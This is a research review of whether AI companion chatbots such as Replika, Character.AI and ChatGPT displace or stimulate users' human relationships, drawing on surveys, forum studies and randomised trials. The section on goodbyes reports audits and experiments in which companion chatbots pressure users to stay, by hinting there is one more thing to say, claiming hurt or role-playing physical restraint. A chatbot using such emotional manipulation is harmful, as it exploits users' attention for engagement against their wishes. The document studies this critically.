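# Social displacement by AI companions: do chatbots replace human relationships?

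## How an AI companion could replace or support human relationships

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing personal relationship, such as a friendship or a romance. Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a companion with a name, a face and a role that the user picks, from friend to spouse. On Character.AI, users write their own characters and talk with those written by others. XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, is older than either and, by the usual figures, far bigger. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports over 660 million users for XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI and 2.5 million for Replika. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts Replika's registered users above 30 million. These totals are hard to compare because some count accounts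 and others count active users.

Many people find the same kind of company in a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot built mainly for tasks and information, such as ChatGPT. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes people using ChatGPT as a confidant and, conversely, the companion app Replika as a writing assistant. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who talk with AI socially. Of these, 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion and only 19.7% named a dedicated companion app. Research that looks only at companion apps may therefore miss most of the people who have an AI companion.

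### Displacement, stimulation and selection

People disagree about how AI companions affect their users' other relationships. Displacement means that using a chatbot causes someone to have less contact with people, or weaker relationships with them. Stimulation means that it causes more or better contact, for example by giving the user practice or confidence. Selection concerns who starts using chatbots. If lonelier or more isolated people are more likely to use them, use and loneliness will be correlated even if use has no effect.

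The first two ideas, displacement and stimulation, predate AI companions. Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, contrast them as accounts of teenagers' internet use. The displacement hypothesis holds that time online reduces time with existing friends and so harms those friendships. The stimulation hypothesis holds that talking online leads to more time with those friends and to better friendships. The evidence shifted towards stimulation. Valkenburg and Peter (2009), in *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents*, observed that several studies from the 1990s had suggested internet use did harm, but later ones tended to report the opposite. The Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context* describes two surveys, of 1,200 and 2,000 teenagers, in which those who communicated more online also reported better friendships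 and more time with friends.

How online communication related to teenagers' well-being depended largely on whom they talked to. *Internet Communication and Its Relation to Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) surveyed 816 adolescents and at first found that more online communication went with lower well-being. The direct link disappeared once Valkenburg and Peter accounted for how close the teenagers were to their friends and how readily they talked with strangers.

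That history does not fully apply to chatbots, because messaging a friend is itself human contact and chatting with Replika is not. If a chatbot increases human contact, it does so indirectly, when the user takes something from the conversation and uses it with other people.

Researchers also have to distinguish loneliness from social isolation. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking connection, which they measure by asking people how they feel. Social isolation is having little contact with other people, which they measure by time, frequency or number of contacts. Either can occur without the other; a student in a crowded house, for example, may feel very lonely. An AI companion could reduce loneliness while increasing isolation, because someone who feels less lonely after an evening with Replika has less reason to call a friend.

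Hours of use settle very little here. Take a man who used to spend two hours of each evening with friends or family and three watching television, and who now spends an hour a day with a chatbot. If the hour comes out of television, his contact with people stays at two hours. If it comes out of his time with people, contact halves. Or suppose that a quarter of the hour comes from people, and that the chatbot gives him the confidence to talk to colleagues for ten minutes more each day. He loses fifteen minutes, gains ten, and ends up five minutes down. In general:

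change in daily contact = *g* − (*s* × *h*)

Here *h* is the time he spends with the chatbot, *s* is the share of it that he would otherwise have spent with people, and *g* is the contact he gains because of the chatbot. An app's usage log records only *h*. The sum also misses some displacement, since he might keep his two hours but take his troubles to the chatbot first, leaving his friendships less close.

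### How each effect would work

People who fear displacement picture it happening in steps. A person bonds with the chatbot, which holds their attention, perhaps for longer than they intended. Human company then starts to seem demanding by comparison, because friends are busy, disagree and want something back. Finally, the person has less contact with other people. De Freitas suggests that an AI companion could compare well because it is always available, reliably validates the user's feelings and seems not to judge. He also suggests another route to displacement, in which people give the chatbot care they would otherwise have given to someone else. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that these relationships have no natural end point and can make users protective of the chatbot, and it hypothesizes ways such traits could lead to poorer human relationships.

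In the stimulation account, the same bond increases users' contact with other people. Users practise saying difficult things where mistakes have no consequences, and gain confidence from it. Feeling heard may also leave them calmer and more willing to approach people, much as a child with a dependable parent wanders further off. However, the lack of judgement that makes a chatbot a safe place to rehearse could also make real people seem harsh. Showing that users bond with chatbots therefore doesn't establish which account is right.

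Only experiments and follow-up surveys can show whether contact actually changes. On bonding, and on how products hold attention, there is direct evidence already.

### Bonding with Replika

Much of what researchers know about how people bond with chatbots comes from Replika's users. In *My chatbot companion*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 people who had developed a friendship with Replika. The relationships began superficially, out of curiosity, and deepened as users came to trust the chatbot and told it more about themselves.

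Xie and Pentina (2022), in *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, interviewed 14 users, most of whom had downloaded the app because they were lonely and wanted someone to talk to, often during the pandemic. Nine felt some attachment to it, and four of those described a deep attachment or even an addiction. What makes so small a study useful is how differently the attachments turned out:

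- After a breakup, one man transferred his ex-girlfriend's persona to the chatbot and felt that she had never left.
- Another talked to it at lunch and at night because his wife worked opposite shifts, so the chatbot filled hours in which she was not there to talk to.
- Some users said that it encouraged them to be more open with their friends.
- One said that the time he gave it had harmed his real life.
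- One turned indifferent and rude to it after social distancing rules eased, because next to real people it had become annoying.

The study shows that displacement, stimulation and gap-filling can all occur among users of one app. Its sample of fourteen volunteers, most of them from a Replika forum on Reddit, is not enough to establish how common each is.

In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) searched the forum for words such as "lonely", "depressed" and "suicidal" and analysed 582 posts from 2017 to 2021. Many described emotional dependence, which means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when it is unavailable. Users also felt that Replika had needs of its own that they had to meet, which is not usually part of dependence on a phone or a game. The chatbot often told users that it had been lonely and had missed them. One user felt guilty imagining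 their Replika sitting by the phone, waiting. Another believed they had "raised" a depressed Replika and could not bring themselves to delete it.

Negative experiences outnumbered positive ones in these posts, 218 to 144, but the posts were found by searching for words of distress, so the ratio doesn't show how common negative experiences are among ordinary users. The evidence on human relationships was mixed. Some people said Replika had improved their social skills, while others worried about what would happen to their Replika if they found a human partner. Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they started using it, as would be expected if lonely people are more likely to seek out Replika.

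PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* reports that users in romantic relationships with Replika often attributed their commitment to needs that human partners had not met, and that they felt safer confiding in the chatbot than in people. The underlying survey was small, with 29 users aged 16 to 72, according to the blog Sex and Psychology.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 101 Replika users to rate several relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. The users rated Replika above a close friend and below only a close family member. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suspected that the group was unusually reclusive. In a similar study that De Freitas describes in his review, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant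 below every human relationship.

### When the companion changes

Users' reactions to a change in Replika in early 2023 showed how attached some had become to their companions. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, Replika's developer, responded by removing erotic role-play for all users without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now suggested changing the subject. Some users wrote of heartbreak, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

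De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 posts on Replika forums from before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share that mentioned mental-health trouble rose fivefold, from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts), but many more posts (321) were about refunds. Anger at the company accounts for part of the reaction, but not all of it. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classed as sad, they found that 40 tied the sadness to losing the companion altogether.

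Forum posts cannot establish causation, so the team also ran an experiment with 320 users of various AI companions. People who imagined an update that made their companion cold scored 51 out of 100 on mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined an update that changed nothing.

A wider study by Do and colleagues covers 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new limits on conversation and OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model, which some ChatGPT users described as the loss of a friend. For 19 of these events, the researchers gathered 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to score every post for signs of distress, and estimated the background trend from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed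 anxiety immediately rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is the least certain because its 95% interval includes zero.

Loneliness did not reliably rise after the average event, but the increase in its odds was 35% larger when a change removed something the relationship depended on than when it left the relationship workable. This is consistent with the chatbot having supplied a feeling of connection. The study cannot show whether users then turned to other people, and it probably overstates the typical reaction, because most events were included only if they had provoked a documented backlash. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, likewise report grief comparable to that of losing a person, and note that no platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

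The biggest gap in this evidence is East Asia. None of the interview and forum studies of Replika sampled users of XiaoIce, whose user figures are far higher than Replika's. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) does examine China, where companions vanished during a national change in AI regulation, but it focuses on whether users' relationships with their companions survive such a change. Drawing on earlier research, it argues that users may not believe they still have the same companion even if the service is running and their data is intact. It does not measure how often XiaoIce's users see other people, and English-language Replika forums are a poor guide to that.

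### Holding attention at the moment of goodbye

A bond with an AI companion would do little harm to other relationships if people ended each chat when they meant to, but companion apps make more money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising when people use them for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave a chat.

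The researchers began with an audit of six apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, and the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there. They collected 200 replies from each app. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, which shows that an AI companion can let users leave without pressuring them. Most often, the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, the chatbot said it was hurt or described grabbing the user by the arm. The audit doesn't show why the chatbots wrote these replies, and on apps full of role-play characters, some of the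 clinging may be part of the character.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether the pressure works. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six randomly chosen replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Seconds spent afterwards (average) |
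|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claim that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The hint drew about sixteen times as many messages as the neutral farewell (the paper's summary gives up to 14) and kept people in the chat for another 82 seconds. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger helped to explain the extra messages that all the tactics drew. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among the conversations the researchers read, three quarters of the people who kept writing said again that they were leaving, many of them politely. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

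In a further test, 1,137 people judged the replies. The needy and coercive lines made them more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others against it, but the hint did not. Companies might therefore drop the crudest tactics out of commercial self-interest and keep the hint, which is the most effective.

These experiments show that a chatbot's wording can delay a user's exit, but not that it takes time away from other people, because the participants were paid, had no prior relationship with the chatbot, and stayed only a minute or two longer. The tactic also works only when the user says goodbye. Users did so in 11.5% to 23% of conversations across the three datasets the researchers checked, though in more than half of the longest ones. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, and the chatbot's claim to need the user was the least effective of the five tactics. These results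 fit poorly with the idea that chatbots capture people's instinct to care. However, the guilty users whom Laestadius and colleagues describe had an established relationship with their Replika, and fifteen minutes with a chatbot is hardly long enough to start feeling responsible for it. Nobody has yet run the farewell experiment on people who are already attached to their chatbot.

### Why a strong attachment does not show displacement

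A person can be deeply attached to a chatbot and still see as many friends as before. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, the companion scored 64 out of 100, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Few people would treat attachment to a pet as proof that its owner has withdrawn from other people. Some attachment theorists think people rank their attachments, so that when one rises another falls, and Xie and Pentina raise the possibility that a chatbot could replace a spouse or a parent in this way. But the man whose wife worked opposite shifts might have ranked his chatbot highly without spending any less time with her.

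Selection also makes it harder to tell how companion apps affect relationships. People with few friends have more reason to download Replika and to bond with it, so strong attachment and social isolation would be correlated even if the app had no effect on users' social lives. Recruiting participants from fan forums makes this problem worse, because people who post about their companion are likely to care most about it.

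Grief over losing a companion is just as ambiguous, because people would mourn it whether it had crowded out their friends or been coaching them towards a first date. Feeling close to the chatbot is also a weak guide to loneliness. Sahandi and Banks sorted their 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. The sense of care and belonging that users drew from the AI rose steadily from the first group to the last, but group membership was only weakly related to how lonely they were.

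None of these studies tracked people's contact with others from before they started using a chatbot, so they can't be used to estimate *s*, the share of chatbot time that would otherwise have been spent with people. De Freitas says rigorous research on substitution is urgently needed. Such research has to measure hours or meetings with people and compare users with similar people who have no chatbot, preferably by randomly assigning who gets one.

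## Randomised experiments on loneliness and contact with people

Random assignment deals with selection bias, because lonely people are as likely to be put in the comparison group as in the chatbot group. The results still depend on how long the trial lasted, when the researchers took their measurements, and what the comparison group did. A chatbot may look helpful compared with sitting alone but useless compared with texting a classmate. Most of these trials asked people how lonely they felt, but few asked how much they saw of other people.

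### Relief after fifteen minutes

The best-known evidence that AI companions help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a chatbot, "Jessie", and tested it in several experiments. For one experiment in April 2023, they recruited 601 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had them spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. At the time, Jessie ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

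| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Texting a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points with both the chatbot and the stranger. The smaller fall with YouTube could be due to chance. The groups are small because the researchers excluded 305 people, most of whom had got one confusing question about the survey wrong, but the results held when those people were included. The disguised chatbot is the weakest comparison because the analysis excluded the 63% of that group who saw through the disguise. Similar averages in groups of 54 and 46 don't prove that a chatbot and a stranger work equally well, and an anonymous stranger is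 a less demanding comparison than a friend.

A week-long experiment in April 2024 tested whether the relief lasted. Jessie now ran on the newer GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. One group chatted with it for 15 minutes a day, while the control group only rated their loneliness once a day. Among the 314 people who finished the week with Jessie, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. Their ratings after chatting were lower than those of the 362 controls, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

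The relief did not build up, however. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups over the week, and no faster among the people who chatted. De Freitas describes the benefit as acute rather than durable. The control group's task also took under two minutes a day, so this experiment can't separate the effect of a companion from the effect of spending a quarter of an hour on any pleasant activity.

A third experiment used a better comparison, because all 1,381 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal, unemotional assistant. It did not fall with a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71, 25 and 12 out of 100 respectively, and these ratings explained the drop in loneliness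 better than their ratings of the chatbot's competence did. However, the researchers assigned only which chatbot people used, so something else about the caring companion could have both reduced loneliness and made people feel heard.

In the published version, which the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes, the researchers limit their claim to momentary loneliness over a day and a week. None of these results measure whether people later spent more or less time with others.

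The comparison with a stranger also depends on what people want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Across two experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis, those who preferred AI and got it gave the best ratings. Those who preferred a human but got AI rated it as no more empathetic or enjoyable than others rated the stranger. Software scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether people had preferred AI or a human.

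Even so, a five-minute conversation affected whom people chose to talk to next. Of those who had talked to AI, 70.1% chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The choice was again between an AI and a stranger, so it doesn't show that anyone would choose AI over a friend.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

A longer trial gave a less favourable result. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, followed 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people are at risk of loneliness. For two weeks, each student had one daily task: texting an unfamiliar first-year student, chatting with a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Li's team had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, as a caring friend would.

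The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and again on day 15. Only those who had texted another student had become less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Sam did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. After the trial, the students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine.

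Li's explanation is that a chatbot gives support but can't receive it. Sam, the chatbot in the trial, expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Unlike the account based on feeling heard, this explanation implies that people also need to be useful to someone else. The trial did not test it directly. Doing so would require assigning some students to give support and others only to receive it.

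De Freitas objects that the student pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting matters when comparing Sam with a peer, because a classmate one has met is already an acquaintance and may lead to other acquaintances. It can't explain why Sam did no better than a journal. Poor memory might, because a chatbot that forgets earlier conversations is less like a friend.

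### Trial length and the choice of comparison

The results from Jessie and Sam conflict less than they appear to, because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a chat, whereas Li measured it at the end of two weeks. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after the interaction. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of Li's study, argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that feeling good in the moment is easy to test but doesn't guarantee a long-term benefit.

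At least one longer trial has favoured a chatbot. De Freitas's review describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. But comparing a chatbot with nothing is the weakest test of whether it helps. Li's journal group had a daily task, which helps to account for any benefit of taking part in a study and reflecting each day.

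The right comparison depends on the question. A university deciding whether to pair up its new students or give them a chatbot should look at Li's human partners. For a housebound person who would otherwise spend the evening alone, the control groups that did nothing are more relevant. Dunn notes that students have many chances to meet people and that companions might be more valuable to isolated older adults, whom this trial did not include.

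### A month of ChatGPT

The largest early trial to measure both loneliness and contact with people came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or whatever the person liked). They measured loneliness, socialising with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

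The conclusions changed between versions of the paper. In March 2025, the researchers reported small differences between conditions. For example, voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same time chatting, and people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything. The coefficients for these differences were no larger than 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. In the October 2025 revision, the researchers reported no significant effect of any assigned condition. Accounts of the trial that still say voice reduced loneliness or personal conversations increased it are therefore out of date.

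The March estimates already warranted caution because they held daily usage constant, even though the conditions affected usage. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Comparing only people with equal usage partly undoes the random assignment, because people who chat for ten minutes by text may differ from those who do so by voice.

The remaining finding in the revised version is that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Participants chose this extra use themselves, and their daily averages in the March data ranged from about 1 minute to almost 28. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves away in the second week, and she becomes lonelier, sees fewer people and talks to ChatGPT more. The data would then link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with people, although the chatbot caused neither. Adjusting for how lonely she was on the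 first day wouldn't remove this link, because the change came later.

All 981 people used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how a month with ChatGPT compares with a month without it. In the March version, average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, and the researchers acknowledged that holidays or the season could have caused this. De Freitas's main criticism of the trial is that it had no group without AI.

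### A shift in whom people want to talk to

Shi and colleagues analysed an outcome from the same trial that the earlier paper had not covered. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a person. They could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, start and end | Would choose a person, start and end |
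|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The researchers assigned the topics, so the comparison between rows is experimental. Compared with non-personal conversations, personal ones made people more willing to confide in AI and less willing to confide in a person. Open-ended conversations also clearly increased willingness to confide in AI more than non-personal ones did, but there was no clear difference in willingness to confide in a person. The groups differed in how much they liked AI at the start, and the analysis adjusted for this.

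These results suggest an early stage of the kind of displacement in which someone still sees friends but takes their troubles to the chatbot first. However, Shi and colleagues measured stated preferences and did not track whom people actually turned to. The assigned topic had no significant effect on how much people socialised over the same 28 days. Almost three quarters of the personal-topic group said they would still choose a person, so for many of them AI had become an additional confidant.

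### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared chatbot use with another activity, which the MIT trial did not do. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and did their task 6.6 days a week on average. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a questionnaire on belonging and satisfaction with one's social life) or how they thought the task had affected their relationships.

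The Replika group did report a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to on days 7 and 14, but the difference between the groups had disappeared by day 21. A wish for company could lead people to their friends or back to the app, so this result doesn't favour either hypothesis.

With 155 people in two groups, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Three weeks of Replika probably did not change the participants' social lives dramatically, but a modest benefit or harm could easily have gone undetected.

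The paper's more prominent result concerns anthropomorphism, which here means attributing human qualities such as consciousness to Replika. People who wanted more social connection at the start tended to anthropomorphise Replika more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported a larger "magnitude of social impact". In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things operates through a third, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting connection and the size of the reported impact.

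The measure of impact is easy to misread. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the task had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends, with 4 as the neutral answer. The researchers then ignored the direction:

magnitude of social impact = average of |rating − 4| across the two questions

Someone who answers 6 to both, on the helpful side, gets the same score of 2 as someone who answers 2 to both, on the harmful side, so a high score can't show that Replika displaced anyone. When Guingrich and Graziano kept the direction of the answers, people who saw Replika as more human reported more positive effects, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.71. This fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that its findings may be cause for concern.

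The positive correlations aren't good evidence of stimulation either. Anthropomorphism did not predict scores on the separate social health questionnaire. People who attributed a mind to the word games also tended to say the games had affected their social lives, which suggests some participants give higher ratings to everything.

### Growing attachment without better social health

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a warmer chatbot affects users differently from a colder one. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 using steering vectors, which adjust a language model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. The versions ranged from one that avoided any relationship with the user to one that was warm, joked and claimed to have feelings.

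The study involved 3,534 British adults in two trials. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered past conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

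The warmer versions were more engaging by 11 points out of 100 in the first session, but by only 4 in the twentieth, while attachment to them grew. People's sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. This gap widened over the month, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily access. Relationship-seeking versions also made people more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot and weaker with the warmest.

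This attachment brought no measurable benefit. The difference in social health between people with warm and cold chatbots was 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10), which makes an important average benefit or harm from warmth unlikely. People also rated the warm versions about 10 points higher on how well they felt understood. The experiments with Jessie suggest that feeling heard relieves loneliness for an evening, but there was no sign in this trial that the relief adds up over a month.

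However, the social health score combined loneliness with social connectedness. If a warm chatbot made people feel less lonely but they saw less of their friends, the two changes could cancel out in the score. Everyone in the main trial had a chatbot, so the trial compared warm AI with cold AI rather than with no AI. The researchers also found that people who had used a chatbot for a month were twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to it as people who had had a single conversation. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

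### Taking AI away from people who already use it

Experiments that give chatbots to new users may miss effects that take years to develop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual design by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. The treatment group stopped for 14 days and the control group for one. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

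The longer break reduced loneliness compared with the one-day break (β = −0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation). It also increased the frequency of in-person interactions (β = 0.18) and reported social support (β = 0.10). Time spent socialising was not significantly higher on average, although the gap between the groups grew over the two weeks. Working time, mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the break ended, those who took the longer break were still less lonely (β = −0.16).

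This is the most direct experimental evidence of displacement so far, but the participants were mostly not using ChatGPT for company. 84.4% of them used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. ChatGPT seems to have displaced contact when people asked it for things they might otherwise have asked another person for. Some participants described going to family for recipes or to colleagues for ideas during the break, and these practical requests are also occasions to talk.

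Participants' accounts suggest that the effect was far from universal. When the treatment group described how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers mentioned an improvement and 42.3% mentioned little or no change. Only 7.7% explicitly described turning to people instead of AI, while 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which might also have come from giving up another app.

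People who had used ChatGPT for longer gained more from the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these long-term users have built AI more deeply into their routines. The heaviest daily users did not gain the most, although they should have if AI displaced time with people hour for hour. The trial did not trace where each freed hour went, so we can't tell from it what share of chatbot time would otherwise have gone to people.

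By the end of the two weeks, 25.7% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 14.1% of the treatment group, though estimates that corrected for this were similar. About a fifth of the treatment group members who finished had broken the ban, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. Participants also knew they had given up AI and rated their own social lives, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. All participants had agreed to stop using AI for $40 a week, an offer that people deeply attached to a companion might have refused.

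### Rehearsing a difficult conversation

There is also experimental evidence for stimulation, from a much narrower use of AI. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations*, Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026) asked people to think of a hard conversation they needed to have. Half then prepared for it with AI, and the other half talked to AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

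Practising with a supportive chatbot did not seem to make real people appear harsh by comparison. The Association for Psychological Science reports that it did not affect how people rated the real conversation, even when that conversation went differently from the rehearsal. Dunn thinks practising helped mainly by letting people work out how to begin.

Since both groups used AI, the difference must come from the preparation rather than from chatting itself. The experiment does not show whether rehearsing with a friend, or writing down an opening sentence, would have worked as well. The task also had a definite end, after which users had a reason to close the chat and speak to someone. People who talk to an AI companion every evening have no such reason unless its designers build one in.

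## Surveys and follow-up studies of adult users

Most of the randomised trials gave a chatbot to people who had not sought one out, and none lasted longer than six weeks. Surveys reach people who have chosen to talk to Replika or Character.AI for a year or more. But because these people were not assigned their chatbots, selection bias is again a problem.

### What users say about their own relationships

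*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard questionnaire, 90% were lonely, including 43% who were severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90% also felt they had medium or high support from other people.

The students described in their own words how Replika had affected their human relationships, and the researchers sorted the answers. About 23% described stimulation of those relationships, 8% described displacement, and the rest reported neither. Thirty students (3%) wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

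Nearly three students reported stimulation for every one who reported displacement, but that ratio is probably too favorable to Replika. The survey excluded anyone who had quit the app within a month, and the researchers warn of selection bias among those who answered. Displacement is also harder to notice, because a student is unlikely to remember calls she didn't make, though she may well remember Replika encouraging her to speak to a friend.

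The thirty students' accounts of suicide prevention deserve to be taken seriously, though nobody can know what these students would have done without the app. Any benefit may not have come from companionship alone, because at the time Replika referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis hotlines, and clinical psychologists had written some of its replies.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 users of companion apps for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* and heard accounts of chatbots both helping with human relationships and replacing them. One man's conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, so he practised on a fictional character who resembled her, which helped him organise his thoughts. One woman no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put people first, but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting with Replika.

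### How common emotional use is

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used software to search over 4 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most of the users they sampled had neutral or practical conversations, and emotional cues were frequent only among a small group of very heavy users.

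An average across all ChatGPT users could therefore hide a large effect on this group. A trial that recruits ordinary users will include few of them, yet even a small share of ChatGPT's users is many people. However, the analysis covers what people typed or said to ChatGPT, not how often they saw their friends.

### Companionship and well-being

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described the chatbot they used most in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Asking people why they use a chatbot may therefore miss many who have become attached to one.

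In one study, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than others who used it as intensively (β = −0.48). The well-being score averaged answers to six questions about life satisfaction, loneliness, support from others and similar topics. The paper calls the coefficient standardised, but the regression's intercept of 4.57 implies that well-being was still on its original scale from 1 to 7, which would make the gap about half a point. The researchers also found a gap when they identified companionship use from participants' descriptions of their chatbots, or from chat histories that 237 participants donated.

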